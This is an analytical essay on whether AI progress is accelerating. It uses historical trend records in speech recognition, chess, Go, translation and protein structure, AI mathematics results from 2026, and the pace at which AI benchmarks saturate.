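The futurist Ray Kurzweil drew the best-known charts with this weakness. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted milestones from the origin of life to the computer, with how long ago each occurred on one axis and the time until the next on the other, both on logarithmic scales. The gaps shrink all the way to the present, and Kurzweil concluded that change is accelerating. When critics objected that he had picked the events, he produced a version that combined fifteen lists by other people. But all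 the compilers were looking back from about the same date, so combining their lists doesn't remove the bias they share. Somebody making such a chart in 1900 would probably have put the telephone, the phonograph and the light bulb close together at the end, and also concluded that change was accelerating.

The physicist Theodore Modis had collected much of that material for a 2002 paper on the growth of complexity. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he argued that Kurzweil had extrapolated it wrongly. Natural growth processes run into limits, so Modis read the acceleration as the lower half of an S-shaped curve and expected milestones to become rarer. Recency bias makes it hard to choose between the two curves, because they differ most in their last few points, which the bias distorts most.

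A count can also understate recent progress. In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner counted more than 7,000 events from a reference history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. By this measure, innovation peaked in 1873 and then declined. He put the rate in 2005 at about seven innovations a year per billion people, the same as in 1600.

Kurzweil replied that the list was arbitrary and so measured nothing. John Smart, another futurist, argued that more and more innovation happens inside machines and technical systems, where historians don't notice it. Both objections have some force, and historians may also need decades to see which recent work mattered. But the decline probably comes mostly from dividing by population. There were roughly twelve times as many people in 2005 as in 1600, so an equal rate per person means about twelve times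 as many innovations a year. Huebner's figures support a fall in innovation per person, which is close to what economists call research productivity, but they are also compatible with a rising number of breakthroughs.

### The mathematics results of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a better measure because mathematicians stated them publicly, often decades ago, and it is usually clear whether one has been settled.

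AI began to settle famous open math problems in 2026. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, open since 1946, which the mathematician Noga Alon called arguably the best-known problem in its branch of geometry. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted the technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions in July, and that OpenAI announced solutions to ten more major problems soon afterwards. In September an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

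On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Hours later another mathematician announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a 900-page proof without AI. If that proof holds up, the hypothesis would soon have been proved anyway, so a count of problems solved in 2026 shouldn't credit all of them to AI.

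djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, turned this wave of results into a count. He ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and looked at when mathematicians or AI systems had resolved the top 100. Thirty-two of the resolutions came in the previous six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

This resembles the popular claim about AI breakthroughs, but steady growth can't explain it. There were at most 31 resolutions in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, or 0.9 a year. The 32 resolutions in six months equal a rate of 64 a year, about 70 times the earlier one.

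Even if the old rate was itself growing, that would explain little of the increase. If resolutions had been doubling every five years and came to 31 by the end of 2025, the final rate would have been a little over four a year, and the six months in question should have brought two or three. Steady growth could produce more resolutions in half a year than in the previous 34 years only if the total doubled about every six months. The last four half-years would then have brought roughly 4, 8, 16 and 32 resolutions, with 12 of them in the year to November 2025, three times the record.

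The six months brought roughly 35 years of progress at the old average rate, by AI Impacts' method of measuring jumps. That is far above its ten-year threshold for a substantial jump, but six months is too short to show whether the rate has changed permanently.

Recency bias could explain some of the gap, but not all of it. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal warns that people are probably more likely to remember a conjecture if it was solved very recently. A ranking by mentions could have a similar bias if the burst of papers after a solution lifted a problem into the top 100. But to explain the whole gap, the ranking would have to omit about 69 of every 70 earlier solutions of equal standing, and mathematicians don't forget famous theorems at anything like that rate.

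djbinder found no support for another suspicion, that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which a fast machine might find by trying many cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

The rate at which people and machines solve famous mathematical problems has clearly broken from its trend, but that doesn't mean AI research has too. djbinder counted AI's achievements in one field, and a few models built with closely related methods could have produced most of them. In Lee's terms, these achievements are applications, however astonishing.

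AI's ability at mathematics may have improved steadily even though the number of problems it solves has surged. Suppose the difficulty of 100 problems follows a bell curve, and AI's ability starts three standard deviations below the average difficulty and rises by one standard deviation every year. AI will solve about 2 new problems in the first year, then 14, 34 and 34 in the next three. The yearly count rises sharply because AI reaches the difficulty level of most of the problems. A real speed-up in AI progress would also make the count rise sharply, so we can't tell from the count alone which happened.

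For the same reason, a later fall in the count wouldn't mean that AI had stalled. At 32 resolutions every six months, the problems still open among djbinder's 100 would run out within about a year. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, thinks AI is using up a non-renewable supply of good open problems. He says anyone can invent new ones, such as finding some very distant digit of pi, but hardly any are worth solving.

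### Problems solved and problems tried

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of open problems at once, all but a few of them from a single model working with a simple prompt. The size of the release depends a great deal on what one counts. These figures come from Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, some of them converted from percentages:

| What is counted | Number |
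|---|---|
| Papers | 722 |
| Problems solved at least in part | 372 |
| Problems solved in full | about 234 |
| Problems with a complete proof in Lean | about 156 |
| Problems from a list of the top 500 | 90 |
| Results of "Fields Medal level" | at least 3 |

Twyman's *The Biggest Day in the History of Math Ever! (722)* uses the top row as the number of problems solved, which nearly doubles the true figure. It also repeats a podcaster's estimate that mathematical breakthroughs were increasing tenfold every month. At that rate, one breakthrough in May would have become 100,000 in October.

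The top 500 is less authoritative than it sounds. According to ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), language models compare problems two at a time on criteria such as fame and reach across fields, and a statistical model turns the results into a ranking. ProofAtlas states that this is not an expert consensus. djbinder's ranking has the advantage of relying on what researchers chose to write about.

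Counting partial results can also mean counting the same advance twice. One of the October papers proved that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern the spacing of the primes, cannot lie in the outer quarter of the strip where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. Leech and colleagues called this unprecedented. Six weeks later Alpöge proved that all of those zeros lie on the strip's centre line, which implies the October result. Counting announcements would give two breakthroughs, while counting solved problems from a fixed list would give one.

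The figures in the table mean little without the number of problems OpenAI tried, which was about 4,000. The model solved 372 of them, or 9%, at least in part. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier reported a 45% success rate. At that rate, the model would have solved 1,800 of the 4,000. The later problems may have been harder, and thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI was trying much less hard than it could have, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the model got worse.

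Attempts have also become cheap. Each solution took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. A lab that can afford ten times as many attempts on similar problems will get about ten times as many solutions from the same model. Part of any rise in the count may therefore come from more attempts rather than better AI, and only the success rate on comparable problems can distinguish the two. OpenAI hasn't published enough to calculate that rate. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), a reprint of a report in The Economist, the company released no data on which problems its model failed to solve.

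Some mathematicians object to counting solved problems at all. *Slopocalypse* (Woit, 2026) accuses OpenAI of carpet-bombing the field to collect as much credit as possible, when solutions are only a proxy for new understanding. Before the October release, 28 Fields medallists had warned in an open letter that AI labs might close off lines of research without producing new techniques or questions, and more than 8,000 colleagues have since signed it. Their complaint matters for counting breakthroughs because proving a famous conjecture used to almost always require new mathematics. If AI can sometimes prove one with existing tools, the solutions to 32 problems in 2026 may contain less new mathematics than 32 solutions would have in the 1990s.

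The largest count so far came in late November. An 18-year-old student in France launched Left to Solve, a website where people can set their own AI agents to work on open problems, and within four days it reported 2,616 solutions. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* explains that many of the problems came from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, and that agents sometimes proved the wrong statement because someone had translated the question into Lean incorrectly. Probably very few people had tried most of these problems. Mathematicians had worked on many of djbinder's 100 for decades, so his 32 are much stronger evidence of a change than the website's 2,616.

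## Did performance jump when deep learning arrived?

Deep learning broke the trend in most of the fields whose records go back far enough to check, but at different times and in different ways. Image recognition jumped in 2012 with AlexNet, and speech recognition began to improve faster at about the same time. Language tasks and protein structure prediction sped up only in the later 2010s, and chess programs barely departed from their old trend.

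### Speech

Researchers score a speech recogniser by comparing its transcript with one that people have made. They count the words it got wrong (S), left out (D) and added (I), and divide by the number of words in the human transcript (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

The longest-running test of speech recognition in ordinary conversation is Switchboard, a set of phone calls between strangers who were given a topic. Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016) quotes a 1995 paper that reported, as progress, a drop in error from around 70% to around 50%. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives error rates of 43% for the best systems of 1995 and 19.3% for 2000, a fall of about 15% a year.

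Progress in speech recognition then seemed to stop. Neatorama's *Rest in Peas* (2010) summarises a May 2010 essay by the writer Robert Fortner, which reported that accuracy levelled off at 80% in 2001, while human listeners manage about 98%. A repost of the full essay, *Rest in Peas* (2023), adds that more data and faster computers had made no difference, and that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found the situation unchanged in 2006.

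Fortner was right that the field had slowed down, but the slowdown probably began after 2004, later than he thought. Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues (2006), in *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program*, report that the best system of 2003 had an error rate of 20.4% on that year's official test, and that IBM's 2004 system cut this to 16.1%. They attribute the gain about equally to better algorithms and to nearly six times as much training speech. Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues (2005), in *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, cut errors by 22.8% in the same year on another test.

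Until about 2010, the leading speech recognition systems used a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves, to describe the sound of each hidden state in a Markov model. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) explains that a deep network could replace the mixture while engineers kept the rest of the recogniser. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reports that this change cut the error rate on part of a 2003 test from 27.4% to 18.5%. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives the equivalent figures for Switchboard as about 24% and 16%, followed by about 8% in 2015.

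That looks like a large level jump, and for a simple recogniser it was one. It wasn't much of a jump in the record, because Seide and colleagues tested systems that go through a recording once and don't adapt to the speaker. IBM's 2004 system started with a pass of that kind, which had an error of 28.0%, and got down to 16.1% by adapting to each speaker and going over the recording again. So the deep network achieved in one pass nearly what the older method had needed a long procedure to do. (The comparison is rough, since IBM's figures cover the whole of the 2003 test.)

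*English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reported a 5.5% error rate on Switchboard, which meant that errors had fallen by about 16% a year since 2011. That is clearly faster than in the late 2000s, but almost exactly the pace of the late 1990s. Over the whole period, deep learning therefore looks more like a return to the earlier pace after a stall than an acceleration.

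The Switchboard series is less solid than a single curve suggests. Saon (2017), in *Man vs. Machine in Conversational Speech Recognition*, notes that his points for 1993, 1995 and 2004 come from other test sets. Also, 36 of the 40 speakers in the standard test appear in the training data, so a system can partly memorise their voices. Saon and colleagues therefore ran their system on older tests that nobody had used for more than a decade. Its error on the 2003 test was about 8%, half of IBM's 2004 figure, which is good evidence that the progress was real.

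Error rates in the series also fell so low that it could measure little further progress. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, announced that Microsoft's system had matched professional transcribers, with an error rate of 5.8% against their 5.9%. Saon and colleagues disputed this because their own best transcriber had an error rate of only 5.1% on Switchboard. On calls between friends and relatives, that transcriber's error rate was 6.8%, while IBM's system had 10.3%. By 2021 Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, thought they had practically reached the limit of what the test could measure. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) largely supports this. It puts the best published error rate at 4.3% and shows that correcting the human transcripts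 and the scoring lowers it to 2.3%, which means nearly half of the remaining "errors" came from the test. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) argues that good results on calls between native English speakers, collected in 2000, don't show that a system works for everybody else.

### Chess

Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, which turn results into a single scale. If one player is rated d points above another, the expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, is

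1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% against them. Because the scale is logarithmic, a player whose Elo rating rises by the same number of points every year multiplies their odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor every year.

Chess programs have followed such a line fairly closely since the 1960s, gaining about 400 points a decade. Nearly all of that gain came from searching more positions on faster computers and from better hand-written rules for judging them. The sharpest jump, in 2008, coincided with a move to faster hardware, and the program that made it had no neural network.

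Deep learning came late to chess and was unimpressive at first. In 2015 the deep-learning program Giraffe played at a rating of about 2,400, the level of ordinary programs in the late 1990s. Then in December 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, beat the leading program, Stockfish, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. That 64% score corresponds to a lead of 100 points, or two and a half years of progress at the old rate. In a longer match under fairer conditions, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, a lead of only about 50 points. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020 and gained roughly 100 points.

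Chess performance therefore made at most a small jump, which fits AI Impacts' finding that the chess record never advanced by ten years' worth of progress at once. The ratings may understate the change somewhat, because top programs draw most of their games against each other and draws make differences in strength harder to see. AlphaZero and Stockfish also ran on different kinds of chip, and there is no agreed way to adjust for the difference.

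### Go

Go programs took far longer to get good. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, the first one dates from 1968, and AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player Ke Jie in 2017. This was partly because more computing power did not always make Go programs stronger. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* describes a period from about 2000 to 2006 when faster processors barely helped. In 2006 programmers adopted a new kind of search that could use as many processors as they had. It plays out many games from the current position and concentrates on the moves that have done well so far. Neural networks followed in late 2014.

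In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Many people saw this as a ten-year leap. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the strong Go program Crazy Stone, had expected such a victory to take about ten more years.

Matches against professionals suggest a smaller lead. On computer-go.info's scale, one amateur grade is worth one handicap stone, a handicap of n stones is worth n − ½ grades, and a top professional counts as 9 dan. In August 2008, MoGo beat an 8-dan professional with a nine-stone handicap, which puts the program at about 1 kyu, the grade just below 1 dan. In March 2013, Crazy Stone beat a 9-dan professional with four stones, which puts it at 5.5 dan, a gain of about 1.15 grades a year. At that rate, programs would reach 9 dan in the spring of 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee.

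Two games can't establish a trend, and a win shows only that a program was probably at least as strong as its opponent. But in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and expected superhuman Go in four years, according to *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote on the eve of the Lee match. Yamashita was off by one year. Progress had slowed after 2013, so AlphaGo was further ahead of the most recent trend than of the longer one.

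Brundage mainly argues that much of AlphaGo's lead came from hardware and effort. Its largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips. He found no earlier program that used more than about 36 processors, and only Facebook's certainly used graphics chips. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two on its program. AlphaGo also had a large collection of human games to learn from. When DeepMind ran it on the smallest machine it tested, which had a single graphics chip, AlphaGo was only slightly better than Crazy Stone. Karnofsky also thought it debatable whether the result should have surprised anyone, given the investment.

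DeepMind's ratings support only part of this argument. Crazy Stone was rated about 1,930, and AlphaGo about 2,180 with one graphics chip, 2,740 with two, 2,890 with eight and 3,140 with the 176 it used against Fan Hui. The second chip added more than the next 174 combined. With two chips, AlphaGo was about 800 points ahead of Crazy Stone, so the one-chip version that Brundage relied on seems to have had unusually little computing power. Even without search, AlphaGo's networks played about as well as programs that simulated thousands of games per move. Brundage's point about effort is harder to dismiss, since no comparable team had tried before.

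In October 2017, AlphaGo Zero weakened the hardware argument further. Brundage had wondered whether AlphaGo could manage without human games, and AlphaGo Zero did, starting from random moves. The World Economic Forum (2017) explains that DeepMind combined the separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions, and puts Ke Jie's rating at about 3,700. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at almost 5,200, running on a single machine with four of Google's AI chips. That is 2,000 points above AlphaGo's rating two years earlier, with far less hardware during play, though training still took a great deal. Ratings based on games between related programs can exaggerate differences, but hardly by enough to account for a slope change this large.

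### Translation and language

At the start of 2017, the available records showed deep learning ahead of the old trend in vision and speech, but not clearly ahead in language tasks or strategy games. Programs had got steadily better at answering questions, and the one sudden gain, around 2006, came eight years before anyone used neural networks for the task. The best method for recognising paraphrases was matrix factorisation, a statistical technique, rather than deep learning. It was reasonable to suspect that deep learning worked well for images and sound but not for symbols.

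Translation was the hardest case to judge. Its usual measure, BLEU, compares a machine's translation with one or more human ones. If p₁ is the share of the machine's single words that also occur in the human version, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four, then

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

where B is a penalty for translations that are too short. People usually multiply the result by 100. In 2014 the first neural translators scored 34.8 from English to French, below the 37.0 of the best statistical system. From English to German, the best statistical system scored 20.7 on that year's test, and Google's neural system scored 26.3 on the same test in 2016.

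It is hard to tell whether 5.6 points in two years is a jump, because nobody measured the earlier rate well. In an open contest run by a US standards agency, the top score for translation from Chinese to English rose from 30 in 2008 to 32 in 2012, or half a point a year. At that rate, Google's gain would have taken about eleven years. But the top score for Arabic fell from 48 to 40 over the same period, most likely because the test texts changed, so the contest results are not a reliable measure of any trend. BLEU scores also don't always reflect improvements that readers notice. When Google asked people to grade translations from English to Spanish from 0 to 6, its old system averaged 4.9, the neural one 5.4 and human translators 5.5.

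The transformer, published in June 2017, scored 28.4 on the same English–German translation test. In 2018, a transformer also trained on machine translations of ordinary German text reached 35.0. The record had risen by 14 points in four years.

Progress on other language tasks sped up a little later, when researchers began to train transformers on large amounts of plain text before adapting them to a task. Paraphrase recognition, which means deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning, has an unusually long record of results on one unchanged test. The best accuracy was about 76% in 2006 and 80% in 2013. Google's BERT reached 85% in 2018, and the best systems reached 90% in 2019. The error rate had been falling by about 3% a year and then fell by 11% a year, a change that was not yet visible in January 2017.

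The older tests can miss growth in the range of tasks one program can do. By 2006 a specialised program had correctly answered 56% of analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, where the average applicant got 57%. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 got 65%. A gain of nine points in fourteen years is modest, but GPT-3 was not trained specifically on analogies. It could also translate, answer trivia questions and write passable news stories, tasks that had previously each needed a different program. No long-run series measures this range.

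### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines its function. CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, provides an excellent long-term record of how well researchers can predict that shape from the amino acid sequence. The organisers give teams sequences whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so no team can look up the answers.

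To calculate the main score, GDT, scientists line up the predicted and real shapes and find the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). GDT is the average of those four percentages. Scientists treat a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

The hardest proteins, which have no known similar structure to copy, are the most informative. From 2006 to 2016, the winning team's median score on these proteins was around 40 or below. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored almost 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2, a redesigned system built around attention layers like the transformer's, scored 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median score across all proteins was 92.4.

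This is the largest level jump of any series here. It can't be expressed in years, because AI Impacts' formula divides by the old rate, which was close to zero. The median also doesn't show some earlier progress. Before 2018, several academic groups were already using statistics and deep networks to predict which parts of a protein touch, and the best precision in that part of the contest rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016. These better contact predictions had only begun to produce better shapes. Each contest also uses new proteins, so a change of a point or two may reflect how hard the set was, but that can't explain the 47-point jump. The contest can't show whether the slope changed as well, because single proteins left too little room for improvement after 2020.

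### The records side by side

| Series | Before deep learning | With deep learning | Verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, Switchboard (word error) | 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000 | 16% in 2011, 8.0% in 2015, 5.5% in 2017 | Slope change after a stall | 1995 figure from another test; speakers shared with training data |
| Chess (Elo) | About 40 points a year | One-off gain of 50–100 points, 2017–2020 | Small level jump at most | Many draws; unequal hardware |
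| Go (amateur grade, then Elo) | 1 kyu in 2008, 5.5 dan in 2013 | 9 dan in 2016; 2,000 Elo points from 2015 to 2017 | Slope change | Few games; very unequal hardware and effort |
| Translation, English–German (BLEU) | 20.7 in 2014 | 26.3 in 2016, 28.4 in 2017, 35.0 in 2018 | Probably a break, of unclear form | No earlier trend on the same test |
| Paraphrase recognition (accuracy) | 76% in 2006, 80% in 2013 | 85% in 2018, 90% in 2019 | Slope change | One narrow task |
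| SAT analogies (accuracy) | 56% in 2006 | 65% in 2020 | Neither | Few data points; ignores generality |
| Protein structure, hardest cases (GDT) | About 40 or below, 2006–2016 | Almost 60 in 2018, 87 in 2020 | Level jump | New proteins each time; soon near the ceiling |

Deep learning took most of a decade to spread through these fields. It broke the trend in 2012 in image recognition and at roughly the same time in speech, but five or six years later for paraphrases and proteins. An average across the fields would show AI speeding up gradually through the 2010s, with no single year in which the trend broke.

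The breaks also tended to come where older methods had stopped improving much. Speech recognition had stalled for several years before 2011, Go programs had slowed down after 2013, and predictions for the hardest proteins had hardly improved in a decade. Chess programs never stalled, and deep learning made the least difference there. Seven series are too few to prove a rule, but how large a break looks depends on whether it is measured from before or after the slowdown. Speech recognition and Go both improved sharply compared with the end of their slowdowns. Compared with the trend before the slowdown, speech recognition in 2017 was improving at its 1990s rate, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol when expected. For proteins, however, extending the trend from any earlier period of progress would not have put the score anywhere near 87 by 2020.

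## Are AI tests solved sooner than in earlier decades?

AI systems now match people on many new tests within a year or two, whereas they took about two decades to do so on the best-known tests of the 1990s. But how quickly a test is solved is a poor measure of how fast AI improves, because researchers now design tests to be just beyond what current systems can do.

A benchmark is a fixed test that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. It saturates when the top scores are so close to its ceiling that researchers can no longer use it to tell the systems apart.

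### The chart and the tests behind it

Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) gives the best-known figures for the claim that AI tests are being solved sooner. AI took about 18 years to reach human level on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about six on ImageNet, and about one on GLUE, a collection of language exercises. A year later, researchers from the same project drew a chart with one line per test, in which the lines for newer tests are far steeper. Potts (2021) showed the chart in a talk under the heading "Benchmarks saturate faster than ever".

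Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, an update from 2023, explains the vertical scale:

position = (score − human score) ÷ |first score − human score|

Each test's first score, the best one in the paper that introduced the test, is set to −1, and the human score is set to 0. If the first system got 50% and people get 90%, a later system with 80% is plotted at −0.25. This scaling allows very different tests to be shown on one chart, but it hides how far the first system trailed people, since a 3-point gap and a 60-point gap both start at −1.

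The table below extends the comparison to 2026. A test with no standard human score counts as solved at 80%, the threshold used in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025).

| Test | Task | Released | Target | Time to reach it | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | Transcribing phone calls | 1992 | Professional transcribers | About 24 years | Saturated |
| MNIST | Reading digits | 1998 | Human accuracy | About 18 years | Saturated |
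| ImageNet | Naming objects in photographs | 2009 | One trained annotator | 6 years | Saturated |
| SQuAD | Answering questions about a passage | 2016 | Human accuracy | 1–2 years | Saturated |
| GLUE | Language exercises | 2018 | Human accuracy | About 1 year | Saturated |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Visual puzzles with unfamiliar rules | 2019 | 80% | Under 7 years | 97.5%, July 2026 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 2020 | Estimated expert score, 90% | About 3 years | Saturated |
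| GPQA | PhD-level science questions | 2023 | Experts, about 70% | About 1 year | 93.8%, December 2025 |
| SWE-bench | Fixing faults in real software | 2023 | 80% | About 2 years | 80.9% on a checked subset, December 2025 |
| FrontierMath | Research-level mathematics | 2024 | 80% | Under 2 years | 87–88%, June 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in over 100 subjects | January 2025 | Experts, about 90% | Not reached by February 2026 | 48.4%, February 2026 |
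| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder visual puzzles | March 2025 | 80% | Under 1½ years | 91.25%, December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Puzzle games without instructions | March 2026 | Skilled first-time players | 9 months, with a special setup | 100%, December 2026 |

The time taken to solve a test shortened mostly before 2019. GLUE lasted about a year, and ARC-AGI-3 was the first later test in the table to be solved clearly sooner. Contextual AI also noticed that scores rose slightly more slowly on the tests it added in 2023 than on GLUE. It attributed this to harder questions and to models getting few or no worked examples.

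Some of the latest figures in the table are a year old. The GPQA and SWE-bench figures come from *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025), and the Humanity's Last Exam figure comes from *Acing this new AI exam* (Live Science, 2026). The best score on Humanity's Last Exam at launch was 8.3%. Labs have since moved on to other tests. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (thezvi) lists nine tests from OpenAI's launch charts of November 2026, and none of them is in the table.

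ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly test scores can now rise. Every leading model scored below 1% when the test was released, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in December, though only with a special test setup.

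### Whose score counts as human?

The human score for ImageNet comes from one person, who practised on a few hundred images and then got 5.1% of 1,500 new ones wrong. A deep network beat that score in 2015. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a test of five untrained volunteers, whose median error rate was 19%. AlexNet had already beaten that in 2012.

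Karlsson's personal newsletter post *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* describes a later study that allowed several correct labels per image and scored everyday objects separately from animals and plants. The median person got 99% and the best model 95%. So AI reached human level on ImageNet after three years, after six years, or not by the time of that study, depending on which people it is compared with and how their answers are scored.

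How quickly AI reached human level on MMLU depends on which humans are the standard. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, the paper that introduced the test, reports that ordinary online workers scored 34.5% and estimates that experts in each subject would score 89.8%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in the same paper, so it had already passed the lower standard when the test came out.

Humanity's Last Exam has a much stricter target, because experts get around 90% in their own fields but nobody could do that across more than a hundred subjects. ARC-AGI-3 compares each model with the second-best of ten people playing a game for the first time. It divides that person's number of moves by the model's and squares the result. A model that finishes a level in ten times as many moves gets 1%, so a score near zero can mean that the model solved levels inefficiently rather than failed to solve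 them.

### Why a test can fall quickly

A test's lifetime depends on two things:

lifetime = gap to human level at release ÷ rate of progress

MNIST took 18 times as long to solve as GLUE. That difference alone doesn't show whether AI was improving 18 times as fast when GLUE came out, whether GLUE's first systems started 18 times closer to human level, or whether both contributed.

A low first score doesn't guarantee that a test will take long to solve. Suppose the difficulty of a test's questions follows a bell curve, and a system answers every question below its level of ability. Its ability then has to rise by about 3.3 standard deviations to go from 2% to 90%. If ability rises by one unit a year, this takes ten years on a test with a standard deviation of three units, but twenty months on a test with a standard deviation of half a unit.

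Test makers also choose the difficulty with current models in mind. *Introducing Dynabench* advised against making a test so easy that it would soon be outdated or so hard that everyone fails. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that leading models initially score between 0.1% and 10%. *Humanity's Last Exam* went further and rejected any question that the models of the day answered correctly during screening. That made low initial scores almost certain and probably made the first gains easier. A model that gets a question right half the time may fail it during screening, so the question stays in the exam, and the same model could get it right on the next attempt.

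Harder tests then replace the saturated ones. In January 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests in its overall index with new ones. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports that the top score fell from 73 to 50, though no model had got worse.

Labs may also train for a well-known test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's results on ARC-AGI-3 and on Witness, a private collection of similar games. Opus 5 scored nearly four times the previous record on ARC-AGI-3, but on Witness it only tied with two other models and improved on its predecessor by much less. One would expect this if Anthropic had trained it on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3, although nothing suggests that it saw the actual test puzzles.

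The test setup can matter as much as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 when the official software discarded its reasoning after every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep that reasoning and summarise older material. If those scores were plotted a month apart, the change in setup would look like a fivefold improvement in the model.

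A test can also be solved sooner if its questions leak into the text that models learn from, or later if it contains mistakes. SWE-bench Verified, the checked subset of SWE-bench, seems to have had both problems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's findings that scores increasingly reflected models' exposure to its software projects, and that some of its automatic checks rejected correct solutions.

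### The case of FrontierMath

None of this explains the rapid rise in scores on FrontierMath, a math test run by Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Only 12 of the 338 problems are public. OpenAI paid for the test and has exclusive access to some of the others, but the top score in June 2026 went to a model from its rival Anthropic. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives its scores as 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest tier. Six months earlier, GPT-5.2 had scored 40.3% on the main set.

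Better reliability on problems that earlier models sometimes solved can't explain all of that gain. When GPT-5 was new, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled all the runs it had from many models. Together, those runs had solved 57% of the problems, and Epoch guessed that unlimited further runs would not get those models past 70%. Fable 5 must therefore have solved many problems that none of them had solved. Epoch's corrections in June, which fixed errors in 42% of the problems, may explain some of the gain, but probably not most of it.

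FrontierMath is much harder than MNIST for people, yet AI solved it in about a tenth of the time. That doesn't mean AI is progressing ten times faster. GPQA took about a year to solve because it was written in 2023, when language models were already close to being able to answer it. If it had been published in 1998, it would have taken about 26 years, longer than MNIST took.

### What studies of many tests found

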